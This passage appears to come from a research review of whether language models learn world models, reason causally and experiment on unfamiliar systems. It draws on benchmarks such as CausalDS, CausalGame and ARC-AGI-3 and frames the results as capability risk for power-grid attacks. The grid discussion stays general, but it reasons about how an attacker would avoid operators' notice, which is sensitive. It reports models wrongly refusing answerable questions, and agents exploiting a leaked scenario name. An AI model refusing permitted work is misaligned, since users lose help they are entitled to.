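In the two networks trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify far fewer intersections to the same standard, only 13% and 17%. This is probably because efficient routes contain little information about what follows a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Networks may therefore learn a poor world model from records of expert performance, even if they learn to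 imitate experts well.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict a system very accurately without learning the mechanism behind it. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn the force that explains them. The network was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

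They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick up a closely related task from a little data. So they trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the correct force for 1% of the observations in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the forces it predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The task was possible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

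Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other 440 forces. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but they didn't recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and developers have since released much stronger models.

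*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it started with no information about which positions were close together. It learned only a rough spatial map, which wasn't good enough to compute distances accurately, or the forces that depend on them. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions it could use. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, but with only the last few positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces.

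This suggests that a network trained to predict the next step can learn a mechanism if no easier method is available. Liu and colleagues call their changes simple and general, but they chose them knowing which law they wanted the network to find. A developer training a language model on all kinds of text can't tailor the training in this way for every system the text describes.

The networks trained for these studies are all small by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. The studies show what training on prediction can and can't produce under controlled conditions. The networks' error rates don't carry over to commercial language models, which have learned from physics textbooks and travel guides as well as such sequences.

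### Unspoken steps in commercial models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used similar interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They studied it with circuit tracing, a method that maps how internal features influence one another and the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way. The paper also reports that the model considers possible rhyming words before it starts writing a line of poetry.

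Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went further with a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that tends to make the model output that word, immediately or later. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect those at the final layer, which determine the output, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. They could then read which words were active inside the model, or swap one for another while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged.

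Gurnee and colleagues asked a language model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was active inside the model, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced its internal representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the answer didn't change merely because the representation of "ant" already contained some "6".

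They also tested planning. Given a first line that ended in "night", the model had "fight" active before it wrote the second line, which ended in "coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned last word had influenced the word before it. This is real but limited planning. It extends a few words ahead, and the model writes every word itself, so nothing unexpected can happen between the plan and its execution.

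These experiments count against the view that language models only recite, because they show that the models combine separate facts through an intermediate step that affects the answer. They don't show whether the models can predict how an environment changes when somebody acts on it, as the street experiment did for the taxi network. Some swaps failed, possibly because the lens covers mainly concepts that fit in a single token, or because the models reach some answers by other routes.

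Gurnee and colleagues found clear evidence of such other routes. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently had more than one way of using the same information, and only some went through the representation the researchers had changed. So a language model may continue patterns in one task and reason through intermediate concepts in another, even when both tasks depend on the same fact.

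### Is LeCun right?

LeCun argues that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. In his view, planning requires a world model in which a system can try out actions before taking them, and learning to predict the next token doesn't directly produce one. He also argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals learn about the physical world by watching it and acting in it. Because much of the detail in that world is unpredictable, he wants systems to learn to predict an abstract description of what happens next and plan with those predictions.

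The best reply is that a network can learn things it wasn't directly trained to learn, if they help it do its training task well. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board though it only had to predict moves, and the taxi network learned which intersection each street leads to though it only had to predict directions. If text contains enough evidence about how some part of the world works, a language model could learn a usable model of it in the same way. LeCun's standard is human-level intelligence, and a system could fall far short of that and still plan well in one area.

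This reply refutes the strong claim that a system trained on next-token prediction can't have a world model, but it doesn't show that current language models have good models of complicated physical systems. The taxi network learned from 91 million routes, or nearly 20,000 for every intersection on its map, and the streets never changed. Most physical systems have no comparable record in text. The orbit network had plenty of data and still failed to learn the mechanism until researchers changed its design, which gives some support to LeCun's view that the design matters.

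### Planning with a partial model

A planner with a partial world model can be very reliable in familiar situations, but its success there is little evidence of how it will perform in unfamiliar ones. The taxi network trained on shortest routes did as well as the one trained on wandering routes when there were no detours, so testing both only on ordinary trips would have given no reason to prefer either.

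The errors can also be hard to see. In the wandering network, intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar representations. If the network mistakes one for another, its next direction is usually still legal, and it often recovers its true position a few moves later. This makes the network more robust, but it also means a step can look fine when the network has the wrong position. Such a system could write a plan whose steps look sensible but, from some point on, fit a different situation from the one the plan has reached.

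The wandering network was most likely to lose track of its position late in a long trip, when it was still far from its destination. A long plan that has met several setbacks resembles such a trip, though nobody has shown that large language models fail at such plans for the same reason. Regular feedback should help, as strengthening the position signal helped the taxi network, but a planner who has to write the whole plan beforehand gets no feedback.

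## How well do current models answer causal questions?

Researchers have put thousands of causal questions to language models. In the tests covered here, a model has to answer from a description or a dataset and can't run experiments. The newest models are very good at reading a causal structure from a description, and most can do the basic calculations. They are less reliable at noticing when the evidence doesn't settle a question, although one of them, GPT-6 Astra, did this well in the only one of these tests it was given.

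Early results were mixed. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models could infer causal relationships from variable names alone, and better than traditional statistical methods could, as Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*. Zhijing Jin and colleagues then wrote two tests where everyday knowledge was less useful. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can identify which causal claims follow from a set of correlations, and CLadder uses questions whose answers come from small, fully specified causal models. Language models of that time did poorly on both.

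### Remembered facts and invented words

As the causal parrots argument predicts, a model can answer a familiar causal question correctly because its training data included the answer, and it may even have included the test itself. A correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

Models can let background knowledge override the data. Du and colleagues simulated people who consumed a drink that either improved or harmed their health, and labelled the drink "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The label had no effect on anyone's health, so the right answer depended only on the data. Across all four combinations of label and effect, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, so they were right only in the two where the label matched the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time, which also made it right twice. Developers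 have since replaced all three models.

Variable names still seem to affect how well models answer causal questions. *CausalDS* (Leban and Sun, 2026) cites work by Yu and Zhou from the same year, in which accuracy on causal tests fell sharply when neutral labels replaced meaningful variable names in otherwise unchanged problems. This doesn't prove that the models had been reciting memorized answers, because an engineer would also find a problem about pumps and valves easier than one about X7 and X9, since background knowledge helps to catch mistakes.

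Test designers can use invented words to prevent models from relying on remembered facts. *CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about things with names like Ziklo. Designers can also generate a new system for every question, as Leban and Sun did for 953 "scenes". A program drew a causal graph, gave each variable an equation and produced a table of data, and a language model wrote a realistic story around the result. The correct answers come from the equations, which the tested models never see.

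Leban and Sun took some of the variable names from a database of known causal relationships, so the models could still have answered partly from memory. To check, they changed the stories and names but kept the graph, the data and the correct answers the same. The stronger models' results stayed stable.

### What drawing the graph repairs

One type of question in CounterBench goes roughly like this, with letters replacing the invented words. X and A together cause B, B causes C, C causes D, D causes E, and E causes Y. We observed A. Would Y have occurred without X? The right answer is no, because B needs both X and A, so without X neither B nor anything after it in the chain happens. Yes is a tempting answer because A happened and the chain from A leads to Y.

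Half of the correct answers in CounterBench are yes and half are no, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o got 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories.

A prompt from Jin and colleagues' CLadder paper helped some of these models a lot. It tells the model to write down the causal graph, identify the type of question, collect the given values and state the problem formally before answering. With this prompt, GPT-4o rose to 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3 to 74.2%, but GPT-3.5 still did no better than guessing. When Chen and colleagues examined the remaining errors, only 12% came from a wrong graph or wrong starting values. In 86%, the model had the relationships right but made a mistake when reasoning from them. They therefore wrote a longer procedure in which the model traces the consequences step by step and then checks them. It raised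 Gemini 1.5 Flash from 68% to about 90%.

All of these models have been superseded, and none was a reasoning model. Reasoning models probably need much less help from the prompt. Drawing the graph is no longer the difficulty. The latest version of CausalDS covers twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and every model had a median error of zero on the tasks that required a graph or a set of variables. But the stories state how the variables are related, so these tasks are closer to careful reading than to discovering how an unknown system works.

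Models still have difficulty working out consequences in some cases. Leban and Sun also wrote a hard exam of 200 tasks, including counterfactual questions about whether a treatment raised or lowered an outcome for those who received it. When the data could settle the question and the model gave an answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 81% correct, and GPT-6 Astra got 64%.

Questions don't necessarily get harder at each level of Pearl's hierarchy. In the easier exam, which Leban and Sun call realistic, models did best on the counterfactual level and worst on the association level. Most of the counterfactual tasks in that exam only required judging whether the question could be answered from the data, while the association level included predicting numbers from noisy measurements.

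### What running code repairs

Du and colleagues tested ten models on 15 well-known statistical pitfalls. In one of them, Simpson's paradox, a pattern in the whole group reverses inside every subgroup. For illustration, suppose 200 patients, half of them young, have the following results:

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young patients | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
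| Old patients | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All patients | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

In both age groups, patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't. The overall recovery rate was still higher with the drug, at 70% compared with 50%, because doctors gave it mostly to young patients, who recover more often anyway. If age is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, giving it to everyone would lead to a recovery rate of 55%, compared with 65% if nobody got it.

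The models answered such questions either by reading the raw data, at least 500 rows, or by writing a program to analyse it and interpreting the output. Code helped the stronger models a lot with the category of pitfalls that includes Simpson's paradox, probably because a program can count recoveries in each age group exactly. GPT-4.1's score in this category rose from 17% to 47%, and the score of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, rose from 41% to 62%. Code also helped all ten models with questions about whether a result still holds for other groups or in other circumstances, raising their average score from 17% to 30%. Across all categories, however, weak models gained little or nothing, and Mistral-7B's average fell from 14% to 8% because its programs often failed.

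Using code made little difference on average to how well models answered counterfactual questions or inferred causal structure from data. o4-mini scored 19% on counterfactual questions without code and 17% with it, and its score on inferring causal structure fell from 37% to 27%. A program carries out the analysis the model has chosen, so it can't help much if the model chose the wrong one.

Du and colleagues also varied how much each question hinted at the pitfall. The easiest version of the Simpson's paradox question names the variable to adjust for and mentions the paradox, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Across all the pitfalls, GPT-4.1 with code fell from 58% on the easiest versions to 20% on the hardest, and o4-mini from 57% to 33%. The models therefore depended heavily on hints about what to look for, which an expert user can give but a novice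 can't. The drop may overstate the problem, though, because answers earned points for discussing the pitfall as well as for reaching the right conclusion, and a model may leave out that discussion when nobody asks for it.

Familiarity with a statistical pitfall can also lead a model to report it where it doesn't occur. Du and colleagues gave models real data on Dutch research grants, in which men had a higher success rate overall. Every model they tested concluded either that the data showed bias against women or that it was an example of Simpson's paradox, though a careful analysis supports neither conclusion.

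Newer models have also replaced these ten. In CausalDS, where all models can write and run code, the newest do much better than the older ones on numerical tasks, especially when measurements are noisy. Still, data analysis accounts for about half of the failures Leban and Sun counted in the two exams, wrong reasoning for 43% and technical problems for 5%.

### How Claude Opus 4.8 got both 82.4% and 0.278

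The first version of CausalDS reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led six models on the realistic exam of 100 tasks, with a pass rate of 82.4% and an overall score of 0.278. The overall score measures error, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

The pass rate covers only tasks with a right or wrong answer, such as whether an effect is positive. There were 34 of these, and Opus 4.8 got 28 right, for an error of 0.176. It also gave 38 valid numerical answers, with a combined error of 0.566. The other 27 tasks required a graph or a set of variables, and its typical error there was zero. The overall score weights each error by the number of tasks:

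(34 × 0.176 + 38 × 0.566 + 27 × 0) ÷ 99 = 0.278

Most of the 0.278 therefore comes from the numerical tasks. For some of these, the model has to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Leban and Sun calculate the error by adding the width of the range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, then scaling the result by the size of the effect. If the true effect is 0.42, a range of 0.30 to 0.50 gets an error of 0.14. A range of 0.15 to 0.25 is narrower but misses the true value, so it gets 4.9. A model that gives a few narrow ranges that miss the true value can have a poor overall score despite a high pass rate. GPT-5.5 had the same pass rate as Opus 4.8 but an overall score of 0.561, because its numerical error was 1.324.

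The models were often overconfident. In the first version, their 95% ranges for average effects contained the true value between 20% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Each model had at most seven tasks, so the exact figures mean little, but even the best model's ranges missed the true value more often than they should have.

In the revised version, each model took the exam three times, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.276, 0.370 and 0.415. Two tasks account for the whole difference between its runs. In one, the true effect is 0.42, and Opus 4.8 estimated it as 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. Whether someone received the treatment in that task depends almost entirely on another variable. Nearly everyone with a low value received it and nobody with a very high value did, so there are few comparable treated and untreated people. The estimate therefore depends on the type of curve the analyst uses to make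 up for the missing comparisons, and Opus 4.8 made this choice anew in each run. GPT-6 Astra was also far off in one of its three attempts at this task.

Someone who asks only once would see one of these numbers and have no reason to suspect that the answer varies. This matters for any plan that depends on the size of an effect, not just its direction. Asking again would often reveal the problem but wouldn't show which answer is right.

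### When the evidence doesn't settle the question

In one CausalDS story, a subsidy encourages farmers in a dry region to irrigate their fields, but they irrigate only where the ground underneath is permeable enough, and nobody has measured its permeability. Irrigation increases soil erosion, while permeable ground reduces it. The task is to estimate the average effect of irrigation on erosion, and a model may answer that the data can't determine it.

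The right answer is that the data can't determine irrigation's average effect on erosion. Impermeable fields never get irrigated, whatever the subsidy, so the data don't show what irrigation would do to them. It might add two tonnes of soil loss per hectare or twenty, and the table would look the same. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, which makes it what statisticians call an instrument. The standard methods for estimating effects with an instrument would work here if irrigation added the same amount of erosion to every field, but nothing in the story establishes that.

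Leban and Sun score such cases separately. The table gives average results over three runs for eight of the twelve models. The columns on answers show how often a model was right when it answered a question that had an answer. The columns on declining cover cases where the model should have declined or did decline, and show how often it correctly declined.

| Model | Answers right, realistic exam | Answers right, hard exam | Declining right, realistic exam | Declining right, hard exam |
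| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 87% | 52% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 85% | 48% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 64% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 60% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% | 59% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 86% | 34% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 70% | 29% | 35% |

On the realistic exam, most models were nearly always right when a question had an answer, but many correctly declined only about half of the questions that had none. GPT-6 Astra is the clear exception, which shows that current methods can produce a model that recognises unanswerable questions, at least when a story describes the causal structure and the instructions allow the model to decline. Each run of the exam has only about 16 unanswerable questions, so small differences in how often models decline them mean little. Claude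 Fable 5.1's results are also partly due to refusals, which aren't evidence of poor causal reasoning.

Some models seem able to tell when a question has no answer but often answer it anyway. On the hard exam, Opus 4.8 correctly decided whether to decline 88% of the time when asked to judge whether and how the data could determine an effect, but 45% of the time when asked to estimate an effect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 79% and 36%. A request for an estimate implies that one is possible, and these two models often gave one when the data couldn't support it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did about equally well on both kinds of task.

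*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang et al., 2026) found a similar gap in older models. It presents 5,147 short cases collected with the help of students from several fields. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer declines to conclude that the ball improves their game and says what evidence is missing, such as a comparison in which equally skilled players get their brand at random. Five models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the newest, named the flaw in 77% to 91% of 1,000 cases. But in about half of all cases, they named the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it.

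Newer models in the same study seldom mistook correlation for causation. In 1,360 cases where a correlation suggested a false causal claim, GPT-5.2 accepted the claim 3.7% of the time, compared with 17.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 1.5%, but Geng and colleagues had used that model to check the cases while building the collection, which may have removed some that it would have got wrong.

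Training models to be more cautious is only a partial solution, because they can also decline too often. Even when a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, the effect can be worked out if the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate step that the hidden factor doesn't directly affect. The hard exam in CausalDS has 30 tasks with this structure, and many models wrongly refused to answer them. GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of the right-or-wrong tasks among them and Fable 5.1 passed 83%, but Opus 4.8 passed only 27% and GPT-5.5 16%. In CausalT5k, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every false causal claim in a set of 100 cases, but also 40% of the true ones.

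It can be hard to judge when a model is too cautious about counterfactuals involving real events. One case in CausalT5k concerns whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan. The right answer is that the description doesn't settle it, because Jordan won his six with Chicago, where the coach, the other players and the injuries were different. GPT-5.2 got about 60% of 200 counterfactual cases right. In 15%, it said "it depends" when the case had a definite answer.

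Someone planning to disrupt a power grid would face many questions that their information can't settle, because outsiders seldom know the state of the grid at a given moment. If a model filled these gaps with confident guesses, its plan would look complete but have unmarked weak points. A model that reliably identified the gaps would be more useful, because it could show the planner what else they need to find out. GPT-6 Astra's results are therefore a reason to take the risk more seriously, even though CausalDS contains nothing as complicated as a grid.

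A planner who doubts a correct answer can also talk a model out of it. Geng and colleagues pressured models after they had answered 304 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 27%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 88% to 85%. Both models now have successors, and the large gap between them suggests that training strongly influences this weakness. Where the weakness remains, it affects novices most, because they may argue a model out of a correct warning and never find out, whereas an expert who pushes back is often right.

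## Can models work out an unfamiliar system by experimenting on it?

In the previous section's tests, models answered questions about a description or dataset they were given. But no description of a real system is complete, because manuals leave things out, technicians replace equipment, and people change settings without recording it. Someone planning to change how such a system behaves has to act on it, watch what happens and correct their causal model. A language model could answer every question in CausalDS correctly and still be bad at experimenting, which also requires deciding what evidence to collect.

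### Three switches and two lamps

Suppose a box has three switches, A, B and C, and two lamps, one red and one green. All the switches are down and both lamps are off. An experimenter first hypothesizes that each lamp has its own switch. She puts A up, and nothing happens. She puts A down and B up, and the green lamp lights. If her hypothesis is right, C must control the red lamp, so she predicts that C alone will light it. She puts B down and C up, but the red lamp stays off. She now suspects that the red lamp needs two switches, so she puts A up as well, and the red lamp lights.

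Her revised model is that B controls the green lamp and that the red lamp needs both A and C. This fits everything she has seen but may still be wrong, because the red lamp might go off when B is also up. Three switches have eight possible settings, and she has seen five, including the starting one. In each of the three untested settings, each lamp could be on or off, so 2⁶ = 64 sets of rules still fit, out of the 65,536 that were possible before she looked at the box. She needs three more trials to be certain, for a total of seven.

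If she had known that each lamp has exactly one switch, two trials would have been enough. Background knowledge therefore reduces the number of experiments needed, and it is essential in larger systems, since a box with 20 switches has over a million settings.

Random faults make the task harder. Suppose a loose connection keeps a lamp dark one time in five when it should light. A single dark result is then weak evidence, but three in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). Testing each of the seven settings three times takes 21 trials.

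### Misleading survivors

In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 language models experimented on a much harder system. MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, led the project, which was presented as an oral at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In the game, an agent designs a drone by choosing how much protection to give each of seven components. A hidden structural causal model determines which drones survive bad weather and enemy attacks. The agent can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches. It then submits one final design and a report explaining its choice, and the researchers test the design on 1,000 drones.

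The agent sees damage only on drones that survive. In one family of scenarios, the best design leaves the antenna weak, because a working antenna emits a signal that helps the enemy find the drone. Most survivors therefore have damaged antennas, which the agent could misread as a reason to strengthen them. In the other family, drones fail more often at low altitude because electromagnetic interference is stronger there, but the initial data don't include the interference. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) compares this to William Farr's finding in the 1850s that Londoners on higher ground died less often of cholera. Farr credited the altitude, but the cause was contaminated water lower down.

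The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones through. The best possible designs get 78–85% through, depending on the scenario, and random designs get 52% through. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its default reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest. The agents ran experiments and cited the results, but most never found out why some designs survived, and only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning.

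Three language models graded the reports but agreed only moderately about causal reasoning, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The designs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the grading. In about 10% of 504 sessions with the antenna problem, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but then submitted a much stronger one. Chen and colleagues also count it as a failure that in 74% of these sessions, the agent tried at most two values for some component. That is less convincing, because an experimenter who changes one component at a time can hardly try more than two values for each of seven components in ten batches.

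Chance accounts for some of the difficulty. If an agent divides its drones evenly, each batch has 20, and a design with a true survival rate of 70% will typically come out about ten percentage points too high or too low. If the agent compares that design with an 80% design, using one batch each, it will prefer the worse one roughly one time in four. Understanding the mechanism helps. Among sessions with 75–85% survival during the experiments, those with sound causal reasoning did 3 points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse. The data's bias towards survivors also hurt performance. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the agents' average rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

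Some agents found the answer without experimenting. In early runs, the game's software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, which hinted at the trap. Where agents picked up the name, their survival rate averaged 18.5 points higher than after the researchers fixed the leak. The hint therefore helped these models more than the chance to experiment did.

### Writing the mechanism down

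*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests a narrower part of the loop, since the model doesn't choose the interventions. The model receives tables showing how a small system of on/off variables behaved under various interventions, and has to write a formula for each variable, such as "Y = not R". A program then runs the formulas to check whether they reproduce the tables and predict the results of new interventions.

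In the easiest version, the model also gets the order of the variables, which means that each variable can depend only on earlier ones. A harder version hides this order. The hardest also hides which variables are roots, meaning that nothing else in the system sets them. That is like handing someone the box without saying which parts are switches and which are lamps. The table shows how often three models reproduced all the data they had received, on the same 100 systems:

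| Model | Order given | Order hidden | Order and roots hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 62% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 28% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 11% | 4% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse when the order was hidden, but GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference, so not all language models have this problem. All three failed when the roots were hidden. A conventional search program reproduced the data for 95% of the systems in that version, so the task was feasible. The models had to answer without running code, and an agent that could write such a search program would probably do much better.

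A formula can fit the data and still be wrong, as with the box after four trials. On the full set of 250 hidden-order problems, GPT-5.4 reproduced the data 63% of the time, but only 29% of its answers also predicted every new intervention. In another version, Batzoglou added interventions until none of the known alternatives fit the data. Every answer that reproduced those data also predicted the new interventions correctly, so the earlier wrong predictions came mostly from too little evidence.

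The AI models did far better when they started with a working causal model. Batzoglou gave them one and asked for a different one that fit the same data, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for 95% of the hidden-order problems, though it had found a causal model that fit the data by itself in only 11%. Most of the alternatives were small edits to the original, but the result still suggests that these AI models can often propose a rival hypothesis and an experiment to test it, and that finding the first good hypothesis is harder. A person can do much of that harder step for an AI model by giving it a roughly correct description of the system.

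### Games without rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games that come without stated rules or goals. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, can take a few kinds of action, and has to work out everything else by experimenting, including what counts as winning. Ten first-time players tried each game, and at least two of them completed it.

To score a level, the test divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI system needed, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the system 20, the system gets 25%. Later levels count for more. The test stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human player, so a system that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%.

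When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. With a score that low, it must have failed most levels rather than just solved them slowly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 attempts by the next generation of models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified an action's immediate effect but drew false conclusions from it about how the game worked. The experimenter with the box would make this mistake if she saw B light the green lamp and concluded that every lamp has its own switch.

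Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This is close to the task in ReplaySCM, except that Astra had to collect the evidence itself.

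Part of the gain may come from training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, though there is no evidence that the model trained on the hidden games. The Decoder also describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This suggests that the gain comes more from familiarity with this type of puzzle than from a general skill at experimenting.

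### Astra's other score

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games, on the same day, with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. From one move to the next, the standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. At the same level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

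The scores of 0.50% and 30.2% come from the official test without such features, so only the 62.7% score is comparable with them. Opus 5 might also have done better with similar features. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness, but the model clearly matters too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier, with much the same features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits these features with tripling the score, but it was still far below Astra's.

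The standard score is better for comparing models, but the higher one is more relevant to what somebody could do with Astra, because a real user would let the model keep its reasoning. EconoTimes (2026) still cited the same two scores at the end of October, so there seems to have been no higher standard score by then.

A harness can also make a model experiment methodically. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against what had already happened and revise it. They report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on the official test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues used the public games, reran those with low scores and kept the better result. ARC Prize has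 not verified their figure. It is also unclear how well such a harness would work elsewhere, since with an earlier one, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another.

### Why the results differ

CausalGame and ReplaySCM suggest that language models are poor at working out unfamiliar systems, while Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best model is very good at it. Most of this contradiction disappears because models of the generation tested in CausalGame and ReplaySCM also did badly on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in CausalGame, both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, and none of the three models in the ReplaySCM table scored above 0.50% on that test.

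Even so, Astra might not win the drone game. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the player sees it immediately, so one trial can refute a hypothesis. An agent in CausalGame gets ten rounds of noisy results, and the data can mislead it about the cause. Chen and colleagues also found that scores in their game correlate only weakly with scores on most other benchmarks, so progress on those benchmarks is a poor guide to progress in the game. A better harness raised the average of five models from 60.5% to 67.4%, but they still fell well short of the best designs.

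Astra recognised unanswerable questions unusually well in CausalDS, which should help with hidden causes. It would probably beat the older models at the drone game, but we can't tell from its ARC-AGI-3 score by how much. The evidence suggests that the best current model can quickly work out a small system that behaves predictably and responds at once. Whether it can do the same for a noisy system with hidden parts is much less certain.

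### Experimenting on a live system

ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed, closed-ended rules and lack the complexity of the real world. The games are also unusually easy to experiment on, because nothing changes while the player thinks and some have an undo button.

A live power grid keeps changing whether or not anyone experiments on it. Demand rises and falls, and operators and automatic equipment respond to disturbances. A change that follows an intervention may therefore have another cause. The usual remedy is to repeat the trial under the same conditions, but those may not return for days.

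Operators can also notice experiments on a grid. If each of the 21 trials on the faulty box had, as an illustration, a 10% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of completing them all unnoticed would be about 11% (0.9 to the power of 21). Operators who notice something odd may change the system, so that what the experimenter has learned no longer applies. Some trials also can't be undone, because they damage equipment or cause an outage and leave a different system from the one the experimenter was trying to understand.

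An attacker therefore couldn't rely on the long series of low-stakes trials that lets an agent recover from a wrong hypothesis in a game. An agent can make mistakes freely in a simulation such as the Zero Energy cyber range, where it also has to test hypotheses, but it learns only how the simulation behaves. It won't discover any differences between the simulation and the real grid until it acts on the real grid.

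## How long a plan can current models carry through?

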